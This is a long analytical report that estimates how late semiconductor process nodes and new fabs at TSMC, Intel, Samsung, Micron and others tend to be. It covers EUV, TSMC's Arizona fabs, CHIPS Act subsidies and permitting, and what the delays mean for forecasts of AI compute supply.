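TSMC gave at least as much notice of its dates as Intel in most of these cases, so short notice can't explain much of the gap between the two companies' slips. In 2016, TSMC gave the date for N7 a little over two years ahead and the date for N5 nearly four years ahead. It gave about two and a half years' notice for N3 and A16, and about three for N2. In July 2015, Intel promised volume on 10nm 27 months ahead, and was 21 months late. It gave about two years' notice for 7nm and was more than two years late. Among Intel's recent promises, 18A had the longest notice, three and a half years, and the shortest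 slip.

The slip ratios, meaning actual time divided by promised time, lead to the same conclusion. In April 2022, TSMC announced N2 for 2025, about 38 months ahead. It took about 43 months, a ratio of 1.1. Intel promised 7nm in about 26 months and took 52, a ratio of 2.0.

There is something to the objection, though. TSMC's promises cover half a year or a whole year, and its starts have been drifting toward the end of the period. It held the ceremony for N3 on December 29, 2022, two days before the promise would have expired. Revenue gives a check on TSMC's own declarations of volume production:

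- N5 was in volume production by April 2020 and brought in about $1 billion in the third quarter of that year.
- N3 started at the end of 2022 and reached a similar sum in the third quarter of 2023.
- N2 started in the fourth quarter of 2025 and passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

N3 was the slowest of the three, which fits its reputation as a difficult node. Dollar revenue is a fairer way to compare N2 with N5 than share of TSMC's wafer revenue, because TSMC's total revenue had more than tripled by the time of N2. By share, N2 looks much slower, with 3 percent in that quarter against N5's 8 percent. N2's share then rose to 8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, and TSMC expects to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027. A forecaster can mostly trust TSMC's start dates but should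 allow another two or three quarters before a new node supplies chips in quantity.

Starting in 2018 also makes TSMC look better. In 2009, yields on its 40nm process were so poor that Nvidia and AMD ran short of graphics chips. Since 2018, TSMC has had more money and more production volume to learn from than any rival, but its good record over that period could end.

### Samsung's 3nm: on time with too few working chips

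Samsung wanted its 3nm process to be the first with gate-all-around transistors. In 2019 it aimed to start volume production in late 2021. In October 2021 it moved the date to the first half of 2022. It announced the start of production on June 30, 2022, six months before TSMC's N3.

Samsung was on time by the October promise, but the first known customer was a Chinese designer of cryptocurrency-mining chips. These chips are small and repeat one simple circuit many times, so by the yield formula they can tolerate a high defect density. No phone maker announced a product that used the first version of the process. Samsung's first consumer chip on a 3nm process was a watch processor, in July 2024. Its flagship phone processor, the Exynos 2500, missed the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, reportedly because of low yields, and came out in a folding phone that summer.

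Real volume production therefore came two to three years after the date Samsung celebrated. An outsider could have suspected this in 2022, because Samsung named no major customer at the launch and said little about yields. Similar silence had surrounded Intel's Cannon Lake. Samsung also had yield problems at 5nm and 4nm. SemiWiki mentions in passing that Samsung has reportedly fixed them, but both nodes were already old by then.

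Samsung's 2nm process is a smaller step because it refines the transistor that Samsung introduced at 3nm. In 2021 Samsung promised the process for 2025, and it began mass production late that year. It used the process for the Exynos 2600, a phone processor for the Galaxy S26. Producing a flagship phone chip within months is a much better sign of the process's readiness than producing a mining chip, although a phone chip is still far smaller than an AI accelerator. Samsung has been more cautious about its next node, 1.4nm, which it promised in 2022 for 2027 and in 2025 postponed to 2029.

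### Why EUV took until 2019

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography slipped by more than any node. In April 2001 a consortium led by Intel, working with three US national laboratories, showed a full-scale prototype EUV machine and expected chipmakers to start using the technology in production in about 2005. The industry's joint roadmap of that period also listed EUV among the candidates for chips in the second half of the decade. Samsung announced its first EUV production in October 2018, and TSMC was using EUV in volume for N7+ in 2019. The slip was 13 or 14 years, and the slip ratio, counted from 2001, was above 4.

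Researchers could print fine lines with EUV quite early, but they couldn't do it fast enough, mainly because the light source was too weak. EUV light doesn't pass through glass, or even air, so the machine needs a vacuum and has to steer the light with mirrors. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light at best. After eleven reflections, counting the mask, about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer.

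The light is hard to make. In the design that eventually worked, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nanometers. Only a few percent of the laser's energy ends up as usable light, and the tin debris gradually dirties the mirror that collects it.

The coating on a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so exposure time is inversely proportional to the power of the light source. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the Dutch company ASML delivered around 2011 ran at roughly 10 watts, and chipmakers needed about 250. If exposing a wafer takes 10 seconds at 250 watts, it takes 250 seconds at 10 watts, which limits the machine to 14 wafers an hour. A fab needs over 100 to justify the machine's price. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer,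 in 2013 and demonstrated 250 watts in 2017, and chipmakers were using the machines in production within about two years. Masks and coatings caused problems too, but source power was the most important figure to track. ASML and Cymer reported it regularly, so the 25-fold shortfall was already public in 2011.

EUV's delay did little harm at first. Chipmakers went from 65nm to 22nm without it by improving the older machines and exposing some layers more than once. A late technology doesn't have to delay a node if there is a working substitute. The older methods were nearing their limits by the time of Intel's 10nm, but TSMC also made N7 without EUV and was on time, so the lack of EUV can't by itself explain Intel's delay.

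Chipmakers now face a similar decision about High-NA EUV, a new generation of machines with optics that can print finer lines. Intel plans to use them for 14A from 2027 or 2028. TSMC does not plan to use High-NA for any node through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Wei said TSMC would adopt the machines in 2030, when he expects them to be mature and cheap enough. Intel has tried to limit the risk by preparing a version of 14A that it can make with current EUV machines.

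### A base rate for process dates

The twelve nodes in the table come from three companies. One of the twelve, A16, is unfinished.

| Company | Cases | Slip to declared volume production | Allowance for a new promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 4 finished, 1 pending | 0 to 5 months | 3 months, then 2 or 3 quarters of ramp |
| Samsung | 2 finished | up to 7 months | 6 months, or 2 years or more for large chips |
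| Intel | 4 finished, 1 canceled | 9 months to 2.75 years | 18 to 24 months |

Intel's median slip for the four nodes it finished is about 1.6 years. If 20A is counted as a longer slip than any of these, the median rises to 2.25 years, because a single case can move the base rate a lot when the sample is this small. The allowance for Samsung's large chips is little more than a guess, since it is based only on 3nm.

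Sorting by the size of the step gives a similar picture. Intel's 10nm, 20A and 18A each combined several major changes. 10nm was almost three years late, 20A never arrived and 18A was nine months late. Of the eight finished nodes that made one major change or none, five started within five months of their first date. The exceptions are Intel's 14nm and 7nm and Samsung's 3nm. All three nodes that combined several changes are Intel's, so these twelve cases can't separate the effect of an ambitious step from the effect of being Intel. Intel's 7nm suggests that the company itself matters, since it was late even though its main novelty was EUV, which TSMC had already used in production.

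TSMC's A14 and Intel's 14A are both due in 2028. Counting from the middle of that year, these allowances put the start of volume production in autumn 2028 for A14 and around the first half of 2030 for 14A. The A14 date deserves more confidence because TSMC reported in July 2026 that a test chip resembling a real product had reached close to 90 percent of its performance target and close to 90 percent yield on a 256-megabit memory block, and that customers' tape-outs were ahead of schedule. 14A's falling defect density would justify a shorter allowance, perhaps a year, if Intel names a large outside customer and starts risk production on time.

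## TSMC's Arizona fabs and how to check a fab date

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, shows fab delays separately from process delays, because TSMC always starts a new process in Taiwan. In TSMC's *Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Wei explained that a new process is so complicated that the first fab to use it has to be close to the researchers. A process has usually been running for years by the time it reaches Phoenix, so a delay there probably comes from the fab.

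### How a fab is built

A company needs permits, for example for air emissions, before it can build a fab, and these can affect when work starts. Many of them are public records. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* covers the start of work on TSMC's third Phoenix fab.

Builders then put up the shell. Anyone with satellite images can follow this step, but an empty shell commits the company to little. In January 2024, while the second fab's shell was going up, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was still discussing which technology to put in it, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*.

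Inside the shell, contractors build the cleanroom, whose filters keep nearly all dust out of the air, and lay pipes for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. Outsiders can see little of this work except the tanks and cooling equipment next to the building.

Tool move-in is the delivery and installation of chipmaking machines. Technicians have to position each machine, connect it to power, gas and exhaust lines, and test it. Companies often announce the first delivery.

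During qualification, the next stage, engineers run trial wafers and compare the yield with that of an existing fab, and customers check that their own designs work on the new line. Outsiders can see almost none of this unless the company mentions its trial wafers. During the ramp, the company adds tools and processes more wafers until the fab reaches full capacity. The added output eventually shows up in customers' shipments and the company's accounts.

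Tool move-in is the best single predictor of first output. By then the permits and the building shell are no longer a risk, and because the tools cost far more than the building, the company has a strong reason to use them once they are installed. Intel's 10nm tools did stand idle because the process didn't work yet, but that is much less likely at a fab that copies a process already running elsewhere.

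Based only on the first Phoenix fab, a reasonable allowance is 16 to 23 months from tool move-in to volume production. Construction began in April 2021, and the first batch of tools arrived 20 months later, in December 2022. Volume production began about 23 months after that delivery, but only about 16 months after July 2023, when Liu said the fab was just entering the critical phase of installation.

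### The first fab: late, on time or early

In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a 5nm fab in Arizona with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024. When the first tools arrived, TSMC (2022) still said production would start in 2024, but on N4, a refinement of the 5nm process.

On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Liu postponed production to 2025. Six months later he narrowed this to the first half of 2025, as Manufacturing Dive reported. In January 2025 Wei announced that the fab had entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. He said good results from trial wafers had allowed TSMC to bring the schedule forward.

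The table measures the start of production, which it places in mid-November 2024, against the middle of each promised period.

| Baseline | Promised period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2024 | 4 to 5 months late |
| Earlier target, as Fortune reported it in July 2023 | late 2024 | on time |
| July 2023 | 2025 | 7 to 8 months early |
| January 2024 | first half of 2025 | 4 to 5 months early |

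In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote that the fab had started "earlier than scheduled". This is true of the schedule it set in 2023. Measured against the first public date, the fab was 4 to 5 months late, a slip ratio of about 1.1 (54 months against 49.5). These figures slightly overstate the delay, because the fab started in the fourth quarter of the year TSMC had originally promised. TSMC therefore met its original target year, despite the July 2023 headlines about a delay, and a forecaster who had added another year to the revised date would have been badly wrong.

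TSMC's annual report for 2023 contains another baseline. In one chapter TSMC expected volume production in the first half of 2025, while in its list of subsidiaries it scheduled Arizona's capacity for the end of 2025. The two dates may refer to different milestones, but anyone who quoted only the later date could have described the fab as a year early.

Outsiders learned only afterward that the fab had reached high volume. In December 2024 the local press still expected mass production in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council. The ramp seems to have been at an early stage, judging by TSMC's financial guidance. In January 2025 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin by less than one percentage point that quarter, and by more later in the year as Arizona and a new fab in Japan ramped up. By July 2026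 the first fab was contributing to profits but still ramping up, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The best outside confirmation of substantial volume is from Apple, which expected to get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

### The second fab and its late tools

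TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, when construction had already begun, and promised 3nm production in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed the date to 2027 or 2028. NIST, the US agency that houses the CHIPS Act subsidy office, later gave the date as 2028. In January 2026 TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), which was still the target in December 2026.

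If TSMC meets the new target, the fab will be about 15 months later than the first public date, a slip ratio of about 1.35, but about nine months earlier than the 2028 date. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) compared the new target only with the 2028 date, so it showed the acceleration but not the longer delay before it.

While the promised start of production came forward, tool move-in slipped by most of a year or more. In January 2025 Wei said the building was almost finished and that TSMC expected to move in tools that year. A year later he put the move-in in 2026, and in July 2026 Chen narrowed it to the fourth quarter.

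That leaves TSMC about ten and a half months between tool arrival and production, counting from the middle of the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle of the second half of 2027, compared with 16 to 23 months at the first fab. Even if the tools arrived on the first day of October 2026 and production started on the last day of 2027, TSMC would have only 15 months. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for production, which would be even harder to meet.

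If the second fab takes as long as the first, volume production would start between March and October 2028. TSMC may well be faster this time, because it has trained crews in Phoenix, its customers are pressing for chips, and it has made 3nm chips in Taiwan since 2022. The first half of 2028 is a better central estimate than TSMC's own date, unless the company reports by about spring 2027 that it is already running trial wafers.

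### The third, fourth and fifth fabs

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab on December 4, 2026. The last column below applies the first fab's pace to each site, counting 16 to 23 months from tool move-in if it has a date, and otherwise 43 months from the start of construction.

| Fab | State in December 2026 | TSMC's date for volume production | At the first fab's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Building complete, tools due in the fourth quarter of 2026 | second half of 2027 | March to October 2028 |
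| Third | Under construction, tools due in September 2027 | by the end of the decade | January to August 2029 |
| Fourth | Early construction | — | late 2029 |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking | none given | mid-2030 |

TSMC broke ground in April 2025 on the third fab, which it intends for N2 and A16. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility* describes the visit that accompanied the groundbreaking. TSMC's target allows production to start as late as 2030, so the date the tools arrive is more useful to a forecaster than the target. If the tools arrive in September 2027 as planned, production in 2029 is likely.

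In January 2026, TSMC was applying for permits for the fourth fab. By April, it had begun the first stages of construction, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). In July, Chen still described the work as site preparation.

The plans beyond these fabs are much vaguer. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, totaling $265 billion. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and beyond will eventually be in Arizona. When an analyst asked in January 2026 how soon that would happen, Wei gave no date. Fabs that TSMC hasn't started building don't belong in a compute forecast for this decade.

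### Obstacles and choices

The causes given for the Arizona delays include both outside obstacles and TSMC's own choices. A company can quickly reverse its own choices, but it may not be able to get permits or trained technicians just by spending more.

Liu blamed the first fab's delay on a shortage of workers with the specialized skills to install equipment. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) cites a report that the company was seeking visas for about 500 people, when 12,000 were working on the site every day.

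The local construction union objected and suggested that TSMC was using the supposed shortage to save money by hiring foreign workers. TSMC replied that these workers would stay temporarily and would not affect the existing workforce or its US hiring. In December 2023 the two sides agreed to work together on hiring, focus on local workers and meet every quarter.

The union had reason to be suspicious, because TSMC was complaining about American costs at the same time. Its founder, Morris Chang, called President Biden's pledge to build the fabs with union labor "painful". But 500 people were only about 4 percent of the daily workforce, so replacing local workers with them could not have saved much on a project of this size. A shortage of even a few specialists can easily hold up an installation, so TSMC's explanation is more likely. There is little sign that the dispute delayed the project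 much.

Gordon also says that engineers who were to run the fab complained about 12-hour days and about training periods of up to 18 months in Taiwan. These complaints may have made the fab harder to staff, but they don't explain a shortage of people to install the tools.

Manufacturing Dive also lists COVID-19 surges and licensing problems as obstacles, but TSMC did not name them when it announced the delay in July 2023.

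Weak demand is the main alternative explanation for the delay. On the same call, TSMC forecast that its revenue would fall by about 10 percent that year and said its capital spending would be near the bottom of the planned range, so a delay was convenient. But Huang said that delaying fabs had only a small effect on spending. TSMC also had little to gain by waiting, because it had already put up the building and begun to install expensive tools. The schedule recovered in 2024, after the union deal and during a rebound in demand, so the timing fits either explanation.

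Choice mattered much more for the second fab. Liu said in January 2024 that the fab's technology, and therefore its schedule, depended partly on how much the US government would pay and on what customers wanted. The Japan Times quotes him setting the same two conditions for all of TSMC's overseas decisions. TSMC was negotiating its subsidy at the time, so it had a reason to present the date as uncertain.

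Customer demand seems to have mattered more to the timing than the subsidy did. The US government finalized a $6.6 billion grant in November 2024, but in January 2025 the second fab's date was still 2028. TSMC brought the date forward the following year, when American customers asked for more chips. The grant may have helped TSMC decide to go ahead at all, but it did not bring the date forward.

The shortage of installers is a reason to allow extra time for any company's first fab in a region, and less extra time for its later ones. The second fab's delay is a poor guide to the current boom, when permits and installation are more likely to determine how long a fab takes.

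### How much faster TSMC builds in Taiwan

TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and was making N5 chips there in volume by April 2020, about 27 months later. The first Phoenix fab took about 43 months, even though it used an established process and Fab 18 was introducing a new one. Exyte gives an example of a very large Taiwanese fab that took about 20 months, though that figure may cover different steps.

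In Taiwan, TSMC can move experienced crews from one fab to the next, and its suppliers are nearby. Liu and Huang both described the US supplier network as still at an early stage. When Wei discussed faster expansion in January 2026, he said most of the added capacity was in Taiwan, where TSMC could make good progress.

A fab that takes longer to build isn't necessarily late. The first Phoenix fab took 16 months longer than Fab 18, but it missed the middle of its promised year by only a few months because TSMC's 2020 schedule allowed about three years between the start of construction and production. It is a mistake to use Taiwanese build times for a fab that has no promised date yet, such as the fifth one. At Fab 18's pace, the fifth fab would produce chips in early 2029, more than a year before the date in the table.

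### What Arizona supplies for AI

The Phoenix fab can make some AI accelerators. Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell GPUs from the site in October 2025. But Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3nm process, which Phoenix will not offer in volume before the second half of 2027. On TSMC's schedule, 3nm production in Phoenix will start nearly five years after it started in Taiwan.

AMD has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix and plans to make the sixth generation there on the 2nm process, according to GeekRadar. These are general-purpose processors, which AI servers also need. AMD also plans to use A14 in Arizona, but it has given no date for making either 2nm or A14 parts there.

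Finished wafers also need packaging before they become accelerators. The compute chips have to go into one package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps data close to the processor. TSMC's main technology for this is CoWoS, and its CoWoS plants are in Taiwan. Its first packaging plant in Arizona was still in early construction in 2026, and GeekRadar notes that TSMC has not specified which chips the plant will handle or when. Until it opens, Phoenix adds no packaging capacity, so its accelerator wafers that need CoWoS have to go to Taiwan, where they compete for the same packaging lines as wafers made there.

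How much this limits AI depends on whether wafers or packaging is scarcer. In July 2023 Wei said that TSMC could make enough wafers for AI chips but not package them all, so an extra fab would have added few accelerators. By January 2026 cloud companies were telling him that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck, ahead of power. Extra wafers help AI more when silicon is scarce, even if the fab uses them for phones, because every Apple chip that Phoenix makes can free capacity in Taiwan. TSMC is converting some of its 5nm lines there to 3nm.

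For this reason a forecaster should count Phoenix as part of TSMC's total supply. In 2022 TSMC expected its first two Phoenix fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year between them. If the first makes its planned 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year, the second would make about 360,000 a year, or 30,000 a month. A six-month delay to the second fab would then reduce output by about 180,000 wafers in total, spread over its ramp. The loss of AI compute would be smaller, because some of those wafers would have gone into other products and TSMC could replace some of the rest with wafers from Taiwan.

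## Other new fabs of the CHIPS Act period

In November 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, three companies announced new fabs within about two weeks. TSMC promised production in Kumamoto, Japan, by the end of 2024, Samsung in Taylor, Texas, in the second half of 2024, and Texas Instruments (TI) in Sherman, Texas, in 2025. TSMC and TI started production in the promised year, but in late 2026 Samsung was still preparing to start.

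All three announcements came as governments were starting to offer large subsidies. The US CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories. By January 2025 the Department of Commerce had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 fab projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

The table shows ten of the best-known projects on new sites or in new buildings. As before, each slip is the time between the midpoints of the promised periods.

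| Fab | First date | Latest or actual date | Slip | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio (first fab) | end of 2025 | 2030–2031 | 5 years | Weak demand and lack of money |
| Samsung, Taylor | second half of 2024 | end of 2026 to early 2027 | 2.25 to 2.5 years | No large customer until 2025 |
| Micron, New York (first fab) | 2028 | 2030 | about 2 years | Late start, labor shortage, priority for Idaho |
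| Micron, Idaho (first new fab) | 2026 | mid-2027 | about 1 year | Unclear |
| TI, Sherman (first fab) | 2025 | December 2025 | 5 to 6 months | Started late in the promised year |
| TSMC, Kumamoto (first fab) | end of 2024 | December 2024 | none | — |
| TSMC, Dresden | end of 2027 | end of 2027 | none so far | — |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2027 | October 2027 to March 2028 | about 6 months so far | New company, new process |
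| Intel, Magdeburg | 2027 | canceled in July 2025 | no end date | Weak demand and lack of money |
| Wolfspeed, Saarland | 2027 | dropped in October 2024 | no end date | Weak demand for electric cars |

If the two canceled plants count as the longest slips, the median slip is about a year and a half. That is a minimum, because six of the ten fabs are unfinished and can slip further. The most likely to do so is Rapidus, a Japanese startup that has never made chips in volume and plans to start with a 2nm process based on IBM's research. Its schedule needs an allowance of at least the 18 to 24 months that Intel's record suggests for a new process, which would put volume production in the second half of 2029.

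### Intel in Ohio: a long postponement

Intel (2022) announced two fabs near Columbus for more than $20 billion, with production to begin at the end of 2025. It broke ground in September 2022. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, Intel later moved the start of production to 2027. In February 2025, Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) gave 2030 to 2031 for the first fab and 2032 for the second. The first fab's slip ratio is about 2.3 (107 months against 47).

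In the update, Intel said it wanted to match the start of production to demand and spend its capital responsibly. Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion dollar Ohio semiconductor plant* (2025) also lists financial concerns and the departure of Intel's chief executive in December 2024 among the causes. Intel had planned the fabs partly for outside customers, but its process problems had made those customers hard to find. ENR reported that the new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed the work again in July 2025 and canceled the plants in Germany and Poland.

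Less than a year later Intel was short of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). By August 2026 it was paying bonuses for overtime in Ohio, according to *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026). But Intel has not brought the date forward. Although it could slow construction with a memo, speeding it up again takes years. In October workers had only recently installed a major roof truss, according to *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (EconoTimes, 2026).

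Intel's spending is a better guide to progress here than its statements that the project is critical to its strategy. WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reports that Intel had put just over $5 billion into the site by the end of 2025, out of a planned $28 billion. A county commissioner told the station that, as far as he knew, Intel had not yet ordered the chipmaking machines, which take about two years to arrive. If installation and qualification then take 16 to 23 months, as they did at TSMC's first Phoenix fab, Intel has to order the machines by about the start of 2028 to be sure of production by the end of 2031. Forecasters can leave chips from the Ohio site out of their estimates until Intel places that order.

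### Samsung in Taylor: a building waiting for customers

Samsung postponed its Taylor fab first to 2025 and then to 2026. TrendForce attributed the first delay to US subsidies that had not arrived. That explanation looks weak in hindsight, because Samsung got its final award in December 2024 and still didn't hurry to equip the fab. By mid-2025 the building was largely finished, but Samsung had no large customer for it. Poor yields on Samsung's 3nm process had given chip designers a reason to stay with TSMC.

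The project started moving after Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips in July 2025. Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of tools in April 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026). That July, a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that Tesla's AI5 chip had taped out for production at Taylor, then deleted the post after the press picked it up (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

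Reports disagree about the start of trial production. 金融界 wrote in September that it had already begun, ahead of a planned November start. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gave a December start. The earlier date may refer to the first test wafers and the later one to a complete working line. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026), Samsung plans to start operating the fab by the end of 2026 and reach full-scale production in early 2027.

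Early 2027 is probably too soon for volume production, since it is less than a year after the tool ceremony. If Taylor takes the same 16 to 23 months after the ceremony as the Phoenix fab, volume production would start between August 2027 and March 2028. Samsung already makes 2nm chips in Korea and may have had some tools in place before the ceremony, so the second half of 2027 is a reasonable central estimate. That would make the fab about three years late. The first shipments may also be small, since only some of Taylor's lines are due to make AI5 chips in 2027. The big Tesla contract covers a later chip, AI6.

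### Kumamoto's first fab: built on schedule

TSMC started construction of its Kumamoto fab in April 2022, opened the building in February 2024 and began volume production that December. The most important difference from Taylor was that the fab had customers from the start. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso took stakes in the company that owns the fab, and Toyota later did too. They needed the chips for image sensors and cars.

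The fab was also easier to start up because it uses 28nm to 12nm processes, which TSMC had been running in Taiwan for years. The Japanese government approved a subsidy of up to 476 billion yen, roughly 40 percent of the cost, in June 2022, about seven months after the announcement. Intel and Samsung waited until late 2024 for final awards that covered a much smaller share of their costs. Builders in Kumamoto also worked around the clock.

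The second Kumamoto fab suggests that Japan's builders and officials don't deserve most of the credit for this. TSMC announced the fab in February 2024, planning to start construction that year and production at the end of 2027. Construction didn't start until late 2025, a delay TSMC blamed on traffic around the site. Demand for the chips planned for the fab was weak at the time, and in early 2026 TSMC switched the plan to 3nm. If the fab takes 32 months from the start of construction to production, as the first one did, production would begin around the middle of 2028.

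Like the first Kumamoto fab, the Dresden fab is partly owned by its customers, in this case Bosch, Infineon and NXP, and it is on schedule so far. TI started in Sherman in the year it promised. It sells its own products to thousands of buyers, so it doesn't depend on signing one large customer. Customer ownership isn't a guarantee, though. The car-parts maker ZF planned to invest in Wolfspeed's German fab but pulled out when electric car sales disappointed.

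### Construction times by country

VerWey's statistics on fab construction times, drawn from the industry database World Fab Forecast, are still the best available to the public. His worldwide average is 682 days from construction start to production, and the table breaks this down by region.

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
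| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
| China | 701 days |
| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

The 736-day average covers the whole of the Americas over three decades, although TrendForce and others quote it as the US figure. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. The US average for the 2010s is based on only 22 fabs, compared with 95 for China.

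Build times differ less between Asian countries for fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month. These fabs took an average of 655 days to build in China and 731 in Taiwan. The United States built none of that size on a new site during the period.

These averages are too short for the fabs companies are building now. Kumamoto took about 32 months, or 970 days, far longer than the Japanese average and a little longer than the American average for the 2010s. It was on time because TSMC had promised a realistic date. Sherman took 43 months from groundbreaking to production, the same as TSMC's first Phoenix fab. The sample mixes simple and advanced fabs, and today's projects are bigger and more complicated than most of them. It also includes only fabs that were producing by the end of 2020, so it leaves out canceled projects and the slowest fabs started late in the decade. For a new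 American fab without its own schedule, three and a half years from groundbreaking to production is a better starting estimate than two and a half.

### What has changed in permitting

VerWey argued that permits were part of the American problem. A fab needs them for its water, its air emissions and the many unusual chemicals it uses.

The CHIPS Act could at first have made permitting delays worse, because federal money can trigger an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act. In October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidized fabs from that review, including those under construction by the end of that year. The exemption does not cover state and local permits. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* describes local officials who worked from a trailer office in 2022 to process the permits for one fab in New York State.

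Micron's New York project had not started by the deadline and went through a full environmental impact statement. In 2024 Micron expected to start building in 2025 and produce chips in 2028, according to TipRanks' *Micron enters PMT for $6.1B in funding to support U.S. memory manufacturing*. It broke ground in January 2026. The review probably contributed to the late start, but according to Tom's Hardware, county officials blamed the delay on labor shortages and longer construction times. The Ohio and Taylor projects were well under way when the companies decided on their longest delays, so faster permits would have made little difference.

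In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab that December, and Samsung aimed to start a second Taylor fab before the year was out. The deadline gives companies good reason to break ground in 2026 even if they are in no hurry to produce chips, so a groundbreaking that year may be weaker evidence of when production will start.

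### Do subsidy milestones make dates more reliable?

Under the original CHIPS agreements, a company receives its money in installments as it meets construction, technology, production and commercial milestones, according to NIST's announcement of Intel's award. TI's milestones include building the cleanroom, according to I-Connect007. Missing a milestone delays payment, so companies have a reason to agree to dates they can meet. The dates in these contracts should therefore be more reliable than those in press releases.

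Outsiders can't make much use of the CHIPS Act award milestones because the Department of Commerce usually keeps the details private. Data Center Dynamics' *Samsung, Texas Instruments and Amkor finalize CHIPS Act funding agreements* notes that the department did not share Samsung's milestones. The first useful totals came from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. In December 2025 it counted 161 milestones, dated from November 2024 to October 2033, and completion reports for 24 of them. By April 2026 companies had met every required milestone on time but were behind on some others, according to Manufacturing Dive's account of a later GAO report. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the difficult milestones were still ahead and the department had amended the awards of 14 companies, in some cases changing the milestones.

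Intel's award shows that milestones may not hold a company to a schedule. In November 2024 the government promised Intel up to $7.865 billion, including $1.5 billion for Ohio. Nine months later it took shares in Intel, dropped the milestones and paid out $5.695 billion at once, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). The amended contract still lets the government reclaim money if Intel doesn't complete a project by a certain date. But it now counts a project as complete once Intel has spent at least the amount of the award on all the projects together, and Intel certified that it had already done so. Intel can also move the Ohio money to its other sites, within limits. The contract therefore seems to give Intel no reason to finish in Ohio by any particular date.

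Even under its original terms, the Ohio award was about 5 percent of the planned cost of the two fabs, which is too little to make a company equip a factory it can't fill. Subsidies probably made the first public dates less reliable, because companies announced those dates while lawmakers were still deciding how much to offer, and an early date made a project look more worthy of support. A forecaster should give more weight to a date that a company repeats after signing its subsidy agreement and finding customers.

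### Which delays affect AI

The memory fabs matter most because Micron is one of only three large suppliers of the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators, along with SK Hynix and Samsung. This memory also needs more factory space. Micron estimates that it takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary server memory.

Micron has moved some of its expansion from New York to Idaho, where it can build sooner. It shifted about $1.2 billion of its CHIPS money there, according to Construction Owners' *Micron keeps NY fab on track, accelerates Idaho expansion*. The second new Idaho fab is to produce high-bandwidth memory and open before the first New York fab, as Construction Dive reported. Micron has aimed to have the Idaho fab operating by the end of 2028. The two-year slip in New York will therefore reduce the supply of AI memory less than it seems to, and a slip at the second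 Idaho fab would reduce it more. Construction Owners also reports that the complete New York campus will open in 2045, five years late, but that delay does not affect AI forecasts for this decade.

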